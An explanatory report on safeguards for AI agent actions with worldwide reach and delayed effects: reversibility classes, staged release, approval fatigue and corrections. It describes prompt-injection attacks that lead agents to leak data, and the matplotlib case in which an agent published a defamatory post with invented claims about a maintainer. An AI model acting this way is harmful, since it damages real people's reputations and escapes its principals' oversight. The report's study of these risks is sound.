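# AI agent actions with worldwide reach and delayed consequences

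## How gates on AI agent actions work

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. Each time the agent uses a tool, it makes a tool call, in which it names a function, such as "send email", and supplies the arguments, such as an address and a text. Ordinary software then runs the function. Agents increasingly use tools that change things rather than only read them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public agent tools and estimated from downloads that tools that change things grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

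Most safeguards on AI agents rely on an easy, sensible routine of trying an action on a small scale, watching what happens, and undoing it if it goes wrong. This works for most of what agents do, but it fails for the few actions that reach everyone at once and show their effects only after months.

### One error in three places

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop asks an agent to announce a new returns policy. The agent edits a file on the shop's computer, emails a customer whose order the policy affects, and publishes a post on the shop's website. It gets the length of the returns period wrong in all three.

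The owner can easily restore the file from yesterday's copy. This is a rollback, which restores the state that existed before the action. She cannot roll back the email, because the customer has read it, but she can send a correction and perhaps a voucher. This is compensation, a second action that makes up for the first without restoring the earlier state. She can delete the post, but readers may remember it and other sites may have copied it. She doesn't know who all the readers are, so she cannot compensate them all.

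The three actions also differ in blast radius, the number of people or systems an action can affect if it goes wrong. One can affect a single file, another a single customer, and the third an unknown number of readers. They also differ in the delay to observable effect, the time between an action and the first evidence that could show whether it did harm. An automatic check might flag the file within seconds, and the customer might write back the next day, but a reader of the post might not rely on the wrong period until a table leg breaks in the spring.

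A gate is a check that a proposed tool call must pass before the software carries it out. Amazon Web Services' developer guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, describes a typical design with three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same kind of gate as a sequence that first applies rules that always block, then rules that always allow, and sends whatever remains to a person. The allow rules limit the number of prompts, because people who see too many start approving them by reflex.

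Such gates are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval prompts of this sort in 15 production systems, four plugins and five academic designs. Nearly all the guidance on how to set them includes reversibility. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, lists it among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the agent's autonomy and the scope of its actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks it first among five criteria because "reversibility converts an error into a cost".

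A gate may have little information about the action it is checking. The Model Context Protocol (2026), the main open standard for connecting agents to tools, gives each tool four optional yes/no hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it touches the outside world. A tool with no hints is treated as risky on all four. The tool's supplier writes the hints and can write false ones, so they don't enforce anything. None of the hints covers how many people an action would affect or over what length of time.

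### The Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposed a finer scale of five Reversibility Classes. In the table, the principal is the person or account whose authority the agent uses.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the registry | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Reading rows from a database | Act |
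| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Committing a code change in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
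| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Changing rows with a database query | Never act alone |

When an agent proposes a call, the classifier looks up the tool in a registry and starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect. It then checks the arguments against an ordered list of rules, and the first matching rule can lower the class, for example when the call only previews a file edit. An unrecognised tool gets R4. The gate then applies the policy. By default, the published software stops for approval at R2 and above, and leaves R0 and R1 to the user's existing rules. A person can therefore still authorise an R4 call.

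R1 guarantees exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. Someone must have recorded the full prior state, the principal must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log meets the first condition but doesn't ensure the other two.

The third condition determines the class of most widely felt actions. Deliberately delivering content to outsiders is always R4 under the scheme, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. An operator who documents a reason may lower other classes, but not this one while the action remains a disclosure. Incidental notices are an exception. If an agent changes a record and the system happens to alert someone, the class depends on whether the record is recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi admit that the boundary is unclear, and a reviewer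 who counts every possible notice as disclosure will rate many tools higher.

In the shop, the file edit is R1 if the agent saved a copy first. The email and the post are both R4 because neither can be recalled. The scale does not account for the number of readers, whether one or a million.

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 suppliers' servers. It puts 333 of them in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the top class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These ratings are drafts that the researchers made with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

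The 51% figure measures agreement with one co-author's opinion, not accuracy, because there was no independent truth to compare with. For 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match to about 74%. Agreement was high at the two ends of the scale, with matches for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. Only one of 31 matched in R1, where the co-author rejected nearly every claim that an action could be exactly restored.

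Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to count where a gate would have stopped for approval. The runs came from two public benchmarks and a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 949 of them contained instructions that an attacker had planted. The gate in this test also tracked the session. Once the agent had read any data, the gate rated any call that could send data out as R4 unless its destination was on an approved list. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie it to a particular action in 29 of those. The gate would have stopped all 29, while a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have stopped 18.

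The extra protection adds only nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs (1,904, against 1,895 for the simpler rule). However, all 11 additional catches depend on treating web page retrieval as a possible leak. If retrieval counts as ordinary reading, the score drops back to 18. The replay also stops at the approval prompt, so it doesn't show whether a person would have refused. With about three requests for every two harmless runs, people may well approve them reflexively.

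In their recovery experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked better, but it stopped without undoing anything when both edits were on the same line. Rollback gets harder with time even for a private file, because other people keep working from the changed version.

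### Where other schemes draw the line

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes: idempotent (meaning the action leaves the world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They count a sent email as compensable because a correction can follow it. They disagree with Waghmare and Sufi about what needs repairing. Zhai and colleagues want an outcome the user can accept, whereas an R4 rating reflects the fact that the recipient now knows something. The first test seems right when a shop gives customers the wrong returns period, but only the second is adequate for a leaked medical record.

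*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating further agents. It puts notifying a customer and publishing in the same class, "hard to reverse". It records population scope, the range of parties a system affects, as a separate label on the whole deployment. A gate that used only the action class would treat the shop's email and its post the same way.

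A number can replace the classes. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that searches a hand-written table for a sequence of steps $\pi$ that would undo a proposed call. Each undoing step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1, and the weakest step sets the result:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

An exact inverse scores close to 1. A compensation loses a fraction for what it fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee, and an external side effect scores 0. The gate blocks anything below 0.80. This threshold allows compensations with small losses, and the ones that passed scored 0.81 or 0.855.

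In simulated customer service, the gate raised average task scores in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. Scores fell most in retail, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. The retail score of one model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. On airline tasks, where the gate helped, a version that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full one, so the gains may come from caution alone. Refusing whatever is hard to undo also blocks useful work, and a business whose work consists of emails and posts could hardly operate that way.

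### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and in 73% a human appeared to be in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

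That is still some 8,000 calls in the sample, and the percentage doesn't measure how far any of them reached. Claude classified the calls because privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting the data. It judged each call separately, using the surrounding context, but could not link calls into a session, and nobody traced what happened afterwards. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and a one-line change to a library that thousands of other programs use would look much like any other code edit.

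The figure for human involvement is an upper bound because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Humans were also less involved in harder work, with involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In other ways, the data may overstate the risk, because some of the riskiest calls were probably tests and some customers may review an agent's output at a stage Anthropic cannot observe.

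### Reach and delay

These schemes either omit an action's reach and delay or treat them separately from the action itself. Reach is how widely a single action's effects spread, from one file to everybody. Delay is the time until the first evidence of harm could appear, from seconds to years. Stein does sort tools by where people use them and by how much is at stake, but a calendar tool with users on every continent may still alter only one calendar at a time.

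| | Evidence within minutes or days | Evidence after months or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reach | A broken formula in a private spreadsheet | Wrong pension advice to one customer |
| No practical limit on reach | An update that crashes every computer that installs it | Global and slow actions |

In three of the four cells, the operator can still limit or remedy the harm. If the reach is small, she can find the people affected and compensate them, even if the evidence comes late. If the evidence comes quickly, she can halt a bad update while most computers are still running the old version. Canary releases use this idea by giving a change to a small part of a system first. In the fourth cell, where the reach is wide and the evidence is slow, the action has already reached everyone by the time anyone can tell that it did harm.

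Four kinds of AI agent action tend to have worldwide reach and delayed consequences: publishing information, persuading very large numbers of people, changing widely used open-source software, and acting on markets or public institutions. Not every such action has both traits. Most blog posts have a handful of readers, and a bad change to a popular library sometimes breaks things within an hour.

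Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts closing a browser tab in R3, while their reviewer put closing the browser in R4. When they tested tab closing, unsaved text in a plain form was restored in Chromium and Firefox but lost in Safari. A gate has even less information about reach and delay, because both can only be forecast at the moment of the call, before anyone has read the post.

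## Why staged release and approval fail when effects are worldwide and late

An operator who can't forecast an action's effects can still try it on a few people first, as software companies routinely do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends this kind of trial, called a canary release, with fast rollback as one stage of deploying an agent. Where a trial seems too risky, operators ask a person to approve the action instead. Both safeguards need evidence of the action's effects to arrive in time. Without it, the operator has no reason to stop a release between stages, and the reviewer can't learn which approvals were mistakes.

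### The canary release as an experiment

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on keeping large services running, treats a canary release as an experiment. A small share of servers or users gets the change, and the rest serve as the control group. The operator chooses a metric, such as the share of requests that fail, and a time window for comparing the two groups. The operator then rolls the change back if the group with the change does clearly worse, or extends it to a larger share if the groups look alike.

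Suppose a new version of a website fails on 20% of requests. If the company gives it to everyone, a fifth of all requests fail until someone notices. If only 5% of traffic goes to the new version, the overall error rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$$

or 1%. On a graph of the whole site, 1% could pass for ordinary noise, so Google's engineers plot the canary and the control group separately, where the fault is obvious. The calculation assumes that detection and rollback take about as long either way. It also covers only failed requests. It leaves out incidents such as a data leak, where one leaked copy may do all the harm.

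A canary has to run long enough for the fault to appear. Some performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial in the middle of the night can miss them. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes, because a shorter trial would end before there was a finished video to check. By the same rule, a canary would have to run for at least nine months to detect an effect that takes nine months to appear.

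Normal waits between release stages are far shorter. AWS calls this wait "bake time". Its typical release process waits at least an hour after the first small deployment in each group of regions, 12 hours after the first group, and two to four hours after each later group. A change reaches every region in four or five business days.

*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the automated monitor that Microsoft uses for its Azure cloud. One part examines the hour before and the hour after each deployment, and a slower part analyses 30 days of data. Most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour of release, though the monitor found one over 32 hours later. It stopped 99.2% of the releases it judged suspicious before they reached production. This record is impressive, but it covers only machine faults that show up within hours or days.

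### When the delay is longer than the stages

Suppose a release goes to 1% of people, then 10%, then 50%, then everyone. Let $D$ be the delay before its effects can be observed and $w$ the wait between stages. There are three waits, so everyone has the change at time $3w$. The effects of each stage can be observed before the next one starts only if $w \geq D$, so the shortest useful rollout takes $3D$.

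| Delay to observable effect | Wait between stages | Time until everyone has the change | First signal | Share of people who have the change by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | After 30 minutes | 1% |
| Nine months | Nine months | 27 months | After nine months | 1% |
| Nine months | One day | 3 days | Around day 270 | 100% |

Almost any business can wait an hour and a half to finish publishing an article or updating a program, but very few can wait 27 months, so in practice businesses will shorten the waits. With one-day waits, the first signal comes about 267 days after the last person received the change.

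The short trial will also look like a success at each stage, because the harm has not had time to appear. Three clean results may make the operator more confident even though they are no evidence about month nine, unless the operator has a surrogate measure, something measurable early that predicts the later outcome.

### Cloudflare's record-order change

A delay of only a few hours let a fault through a staged release at Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure. Its free service 1.1.1.1 is a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. When the name is an alias for another name, the resolver's answer contains an alias record, called a CNAME, as well as the address.

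Neuteboom's *What came first*, Cloudflare's account of the incident, traces it to a change meant to save memory. The new code sometimes put the alias after the address instead of before it. Most software can handle either order, but some programs read the answer only once, from top to bottom. They skip the address because it belongs to a name they aren't yet looking for, then find the alias, run out of records, and treat the answer as empty. A standard Linux function for looking up names had this problem, and three models of Cisco network switches went into reboot loops.

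Cloudflare added the change to its code on 2 December 2025 and to its testing environment on 10 December. The global release began at 23:48 UTC on 7 January 2026 and had reached 90% of servers by 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident at 18:19, about eighteen and a half hours after the release began. It started reverting the change eight minutes later and finished at 19:55.

Cloudflare had no test for the order of the records, because the 1987 standard is ambiguous about whether aliases must come first. Neuteboom doesn't explain why Cloudflare didn't detect the fault in the earlier stages. One possible reason is that lookups failed only when part of a stored answer had expired and the software receiving the answer read the records in order. Cloudflare may also have missed the fault because its own servers were sending out answers as usual, while the lookups were failing on other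 people's machines.

This incident was easier to handle than one caused by a global action with delayed effects. The evidence took hours to appear rather than months, and putting the old order back ended the failures. Cloudflare's public status notice, *Global Issues with 1.1.1.1 public resolver* (2026), marked the incident as resolved at 20:25 the same evening.

*The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025), a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, argues that slow rollouts can hide a fault. If a bad change reaches every server at once, the error graph jumps, and engineers can match the jump to the change. If the change goes to 1% of traffic, then 5%, then 10%, errors rise gradually and the graph doesn't clearly show when they began. A fault missed during the rollout then takes longer to diagnose, and the damage continues in the meantime. The post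 favors releasing region by region, because engineers usually already have separate graphs for each region.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the chance of catching the fault during the rollout, $B$ the harm that catching it would avoid, and $C$ the extra harm from a slower diagnosis if it gets through. A gradual rollout is worth it when

$$pB > (1-p)C$$

The post gives no measurements of $C$, so it is unclear how often $C$ outweighs the benefit. When an effect takes nine months to appear and the rollout takes three days, $p$ is close to zero and there is almost no benefit. $C$ is probably small too, since three days of blurring hardly matter over nine months. It would grow if an operator stretched the rollout over several months but still finished before the effect appeared.

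Late faults are hard to trace even with good tools. In one case that Li and colleagues describe, an update to a background program on Azure's machines deleted an important folder. Nothing failed until a customer updated an operating system that used the folder, and the monitor attributed the failure to the customer's update. The monitor gives more weight to deployments shortly before a fault, which is sensible when most faults appear soon after the deployment that caused them. Azure was making more than 300 deployments a day, so a fault with a nine-month delay would have about 81,000 candidate causes.

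### Losing the control group

A canary release also needs people who haven't received the change. If an agent publishes a post that anyone can read or moves a price that every trader sees, there may be no control group. The operator can then only compare the world before and after the action.

Google considers before/after comparisons risky even for software, because time is one of the biggest causes of change in any metric. If a company releases an update on a Monday, it may compare a working day with a weekend. Whatever got worse after the release might have got worse anyway. A longer window adds noise, because more unrelated things happen in it. Over nine months there will be a change of season, new products from competitors, and perhaps an election. A before/after comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effects of the agent's action.

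A staged release with one-day waits leaves almost no useful comparison between groups by the time evidence of delayed harm arrives. On day 270, the first 1% of people have had the change for 270 days and the last half have had it for 267, a difference of only three days. Comparing these groups would reveal the harm only if it struck everyone after almost exactly the same interval. A holdout, which is a control group left unexposed for months or years, would solve this, but only for actions that let the operator leave some people out.

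Even a real control group can be contaminated. In Google's example, one user's computer sends two requests in a row. The new version handles the first, and its response changes what the computer asks for next. The second request goes to the old version, which now behaves differently because of a change it never received. The two groups may also share databases and networks, so a faulty new version can slow down both groups. The comparison then shows little difference, and the change passes. Google advises checking the absolute level of service as well.

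People contaminate control groups much more thoroughly than servers do. Suppose an agent sends a misleading savings tip to 1% of a town's residents, and they pass it on to their neighbours. The other 99% become almost as likely to follow it, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks towards zero and the trial looks safer the further the tip spreads. Checking absolute levels would help a little, but that is a before/after comparison again.

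### Reviewers who never learn the outcome

Even if nobody can test an action, a person can still decide whether to approve it. But reviewers' judgement depends on their experience. To be well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, they have to find out what happened to the things they approved. A programmer who approves a bad change and sees the site crash the next day will be more careful with later changes.

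Suppose instead that the outcome takes nine months and the agent takes 100 such actions a day. The reviewer will have decided on

$$100 \times 270 = 27{,}000$$

actions before the first verdict arrives. By then the developer has probably replaced the model behind the agent, so the lesson may concern an agent that nobody uses any more. The verdict may not even identify the action responsible.

Until any harm appears, the reviewer sees only that nothing bad has happened, which could easily make people less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last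 tenth of reviews.

Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so they can't rule out that it improved and that approving more of it was reasonable. One remedy they propose is to show reviewers their own approval trend next to the defects later found in the code. If an action's effects take nine months to appear, reviewers would see no defects from it for the first nine months.

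Reviewers also disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured agreement on 125 hand-labelled agent actions and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Outcomes would settle many of these disputes if they came quickly. The paper also treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request draws on.

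Fast feedback doesn't guarantee careful review either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, damage that users can often see for themselves. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports had both problems). When the effects are slow, users don't even get the unpleasant surprise that might persuade them to switch the prompts back on.

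Replacing the reviewer with software doesn't avoid the problem. The part of Azure's monitor that decides whether to stop a release learned from past deployments that engineers had already judged good or bad. If an action's outcome took nine months to appear, engineers would have to wait that long before they could judge it and the software could learn from it.

A competent reviewer can spot a false statement or a wrong recipient without waiting for the outcome, and approval is worth having for that alone. But it doesn't help with actions that look fine and turn out badly. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseeing an agent takes knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and intervention in time. When an action's effects are worldwide and slow to appear, a reviewer could have the first three in full and still get the evidence too late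 to intervene.

### Harm that builds up across actions

A gate can let through a great deal of harm even when every decision is correct. Suppose it blocks any action whose expected harm exceeds a limit $\tau$. Then $N$ actions that each fall just below the limit can have a total expected harm of almost $N\tau$. For the agent with 100 actions a day, the total reaches nearly $27{,}000\tau$ before the first evidence comes in.

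Approval can fail even within a single task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name.

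In one study, 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next step | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the next step | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
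| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the difference from the plain log could be chance. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

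Hossain and colleagues also had one monitor that recorded everything the agent did and a user who had written down what was forbidden. When harm builds up across thousands of agents that belong to different companies, no approval gate has the other gates' records, and often nobody has set a rule for the total harm.

Sometimes the harm begins only above a threshold. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of an attacker facing an unfamiliar computer system. An AI system might explain the architecture, interpret some logs and adapt existing code. Each piece of help is acceptable by itself, but together they can remove the obstacle that made the attack impractical. The paper also notes that many institutions depend on large-scale action requiring a lot of effort, and that AI output produced with little effort can overwhelm them.

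Suppose a public office can answer 1,000 letters a day, and 300 agents each send it five polite, accurate letters a day on behalf of their users. The office falls behind by 500 letters a day and has a backlog of 135,000 after nine months. A gate that checked each letter would correctly approve every one. A canary release to three agents wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would send only 15 letters a day and the office would answer them all. The office wouldn't reach capacity until 200 agents were writing to it.

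Small trials miss rare harms. If an action harms one person in 100,000, a canary release to 10,000 people will probably harm no one, but a release to a billion people would harm about 10,000. Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* describes a milder version of this problem in cloud computing, where some faults are barely detectable in any one cluster of machines. Azure's monitor therefore combines data from many clusters. No equivalent monitor combines the effects of every company's agents. Markets have the same difficulty. For instance, some pricing algorithms affected prices only long after sellers adopted them.

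### What staging still handles

Staging works if the operator can wait at least as long as the effect takes to appear and can keep some people unaffected until then. Many actions with wide reach, including many software updates, meet both conditions. An operator who can wait 30 days between stages would complete the four stages in 90 days and could catch effects that appear within a month.

Staged release can also work for some actions with slow effects. If an agent redesigns a tax form, the authority can introduce it in one region and collect a full year of returns, as long as other regions keep using the old form. Even a 27-month rollout may be acceptable for a permanent rule that nobody needs urgently. The region would have to be large enough for rare errors to show, and a form that worked there could still overload a national helpline.

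Staging can also catch faults that appear quickly, even when an action's main effects come late. If an agent is about to email a million people, emailing a thousand of them first will reveal a broken link or a wrong currency symbol, but not whether the advice leaves people worse off next year.

An operator can test a new version of the agent itself without releasing everything it produces. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a canary stage for agents that modify themselves, with a fixed condition for stopping and someone authorised to stop it. Restoring the old configuration doesn't reverse what the new version has already done outside. Splitting traffic between the old and new versions may therefore be enough for an agent that only summarises documents, while an agent that changes records may need approval for each action or a shadow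 mode, in which it runs without acting on the live system. A publishing agent in shadow mode could draft a month of posts for its operator to inspect, but without readers the test wouldn't show the posts' effects.

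## Publishing information that cannot be recalled

The further the agent's mistaken post has spread, the less it will help the owner of the furniture shop to delete it. The times below are approximate, and a page that nobody links to may never get past the first row or two.

| Step | When it usually happens | What deleting the original still does |
|---|---|---|
| People read the post | Within minutes | Prevents new readers, but the earlier ones still know what they read |
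| Readers and web archives copy it | Minutes to days | Nothing for copies that already exist |
| Search engines list it | Hours to weeks | Removes the listing, usually after the engine next visits the page |
| Journalists and other sites report it | Hours to days | Nothing, because each publisher has to correct its own page |
| AI developers collect it as training data | Weeks to months | Only prevents later collection |
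| People use models trained on it | Months to years | Nothing |

Once somebody else controls a copy, deleting the original no longer removes the information. Search listings are an exception because search engines update them to match the original. An archive may take down its copy on request, but the original's owner would first have to know that the copy exists.

The last step, training a model on the published page, is the hardest to undo. A developer can leave a page out of the next training run but can't simply delete it from a finished model, because training spreads each page's influence across the model's parameters. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a post on the day it appears, before any model has been trained on it.

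### The matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a free library that Python programmers use to draw charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers received so many poor AI-written contributions that they began to require a human who could show that they understood any new code. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement anyway. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, had written up that task so that beginners could learn from it. He closed the agent's request on 10 February.

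The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the post to 11 February. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of his four posts on the case, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had looked through his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised in the code discussion and in a new post, but the original accusation stayed online.

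The story spread within days. Willison wrote about it on 12 February, and someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story became popular on the forum Hacker News. By 19 February, when Schneier (2026) shared the story in *Malicious AI*, the Wall Street Journal had also covered it. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his reply or the full discussion. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that many readers never saw the correction.

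On the afternoon of Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica added to the false information by publishing an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's own words. Ars Technica took the article down the same day, but an archive had already saved it, and Shambaugh linked to that copy as evidence.

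Shambaugh's blog blocks AI systems from collecting its text. He guessed that ChatGPT made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open the page. If he was right, a common privacy measure backfired. An AI system that can read an accusation but not the reply will give a one-sided account of the dispute.

Removing the article created another problem. Once a false claim has spread, deleting the original can remove the evidence people need to judge the copies. The retraction notice said only that the story "did not meet our standards", and Shambaugh reported in his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, that some people had taken this to mean the agent's attack never happened as described. He asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction. For the same reason, he later asked GitHub, which hosts the code, not to delete the agent's account.

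The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He called the project a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. He had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, and he usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he neither ordered the attack nor read it before it went up. In effect, he had removed human review from an action in the top class of Waghmare and Sufi's scale. Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, notes that the operator didn't explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack was published.

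No outsider can verify this account. GitHub's records show that the agent worked around the clock for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in, which fits an unsupervised program. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Who decided to write the post makes little difference to whether it could be recalled, since it would have spread just as far in each case.

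The slower effects are still unknown. Shambaugh wondered whether an employer's chatbot might one day find the post and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite. When he asked several chatbots to research the case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. A commenter pointed out that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse, so these results may be a poor guide to how future models will treat the story.

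### Whether corrections catch up

Scientific publishing offers a good test of whether corrections work, because a retraction is formal, public and permanently attached to the paper. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 7,813 retracted papers in the biomedical database PubMed. It found 13,252 passages in open-access papers that cited one of them after its retraction. Only 722 of these passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. The rest cited the retracted work in much the same way as passages published before the retraction.

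Some of those authors had probably finished writing before the retraction, since a paper can take months to appear. Others may have mentioned the retraction elsewhere in the text. Still, these professional readers had a searchable record of retractions, and a shop's customers have nothing like it. The study also found that citations of old retracted papers eventually died out, so an error may stop spreading after many years simply because people lose interest in the subject.

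Reading a correction doesn't always remove the false belief either. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, gave people a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants could remember the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. They did this less when the experimenters supplied another cause, such as arson. A correction seems to work better if it replaces the explanation it removes.

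On average, though, the remaining effect is small. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 such studies with 6,527 participants and found an effect of $r = -0.05$, where zero would mean that corrections had removed all of the misinformation's influence. Corrections worked less well if they came after a delay, if people had heard the false claim several times, or if the claim had come from a credible source. They worked better when the original source made them.

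Every participant in these experiments sees the correction, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. If a million people read a false post and 50,000 of them see the correction, it doesn't change what the other 950,000 believe, even if it persuades everyone who reads it. Failing to reach readers seems to be a bigger obstacle than their resistance to correction, and both get worse the longer the post's effects take to appear. An operator who learns after nine months that a post was wrong has to find readers who are no longer following the subject, and many of them will have repeated the claim by then.

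Shambaugh was unusually well placed to respond. He knew that his accuser was an AI agent, understood how such agents work, and had hours free to write a rebuttal the same day. He thinks the rebuttal worked, for now, but wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready."

### The unilateralist's curse

The decision to publish information that cannot be recalled has to be right the first time. Often several people or agents hold the same information, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such a group will release too much even if every member wants only the common good. In one of their examples, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it in the late 1970s, although four governments are thought to have known the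 mechanism and kept it secret.

In their model, a release has a true value $V^*$, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of $N$ actors sees only an estimate, $V^*$ plus a random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. Let $p$ be the chance that one actor's error is large enough to make a harmful release look good. All $N$ actors hold back with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one publishes is

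$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Harmful information can be released even when nobody is reckless or selfish. If 20 actors are each independently wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one makes a harmful release is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 actors, it is over 99%. The most optimistic member of the group always decides the outcome, and that member's estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows.

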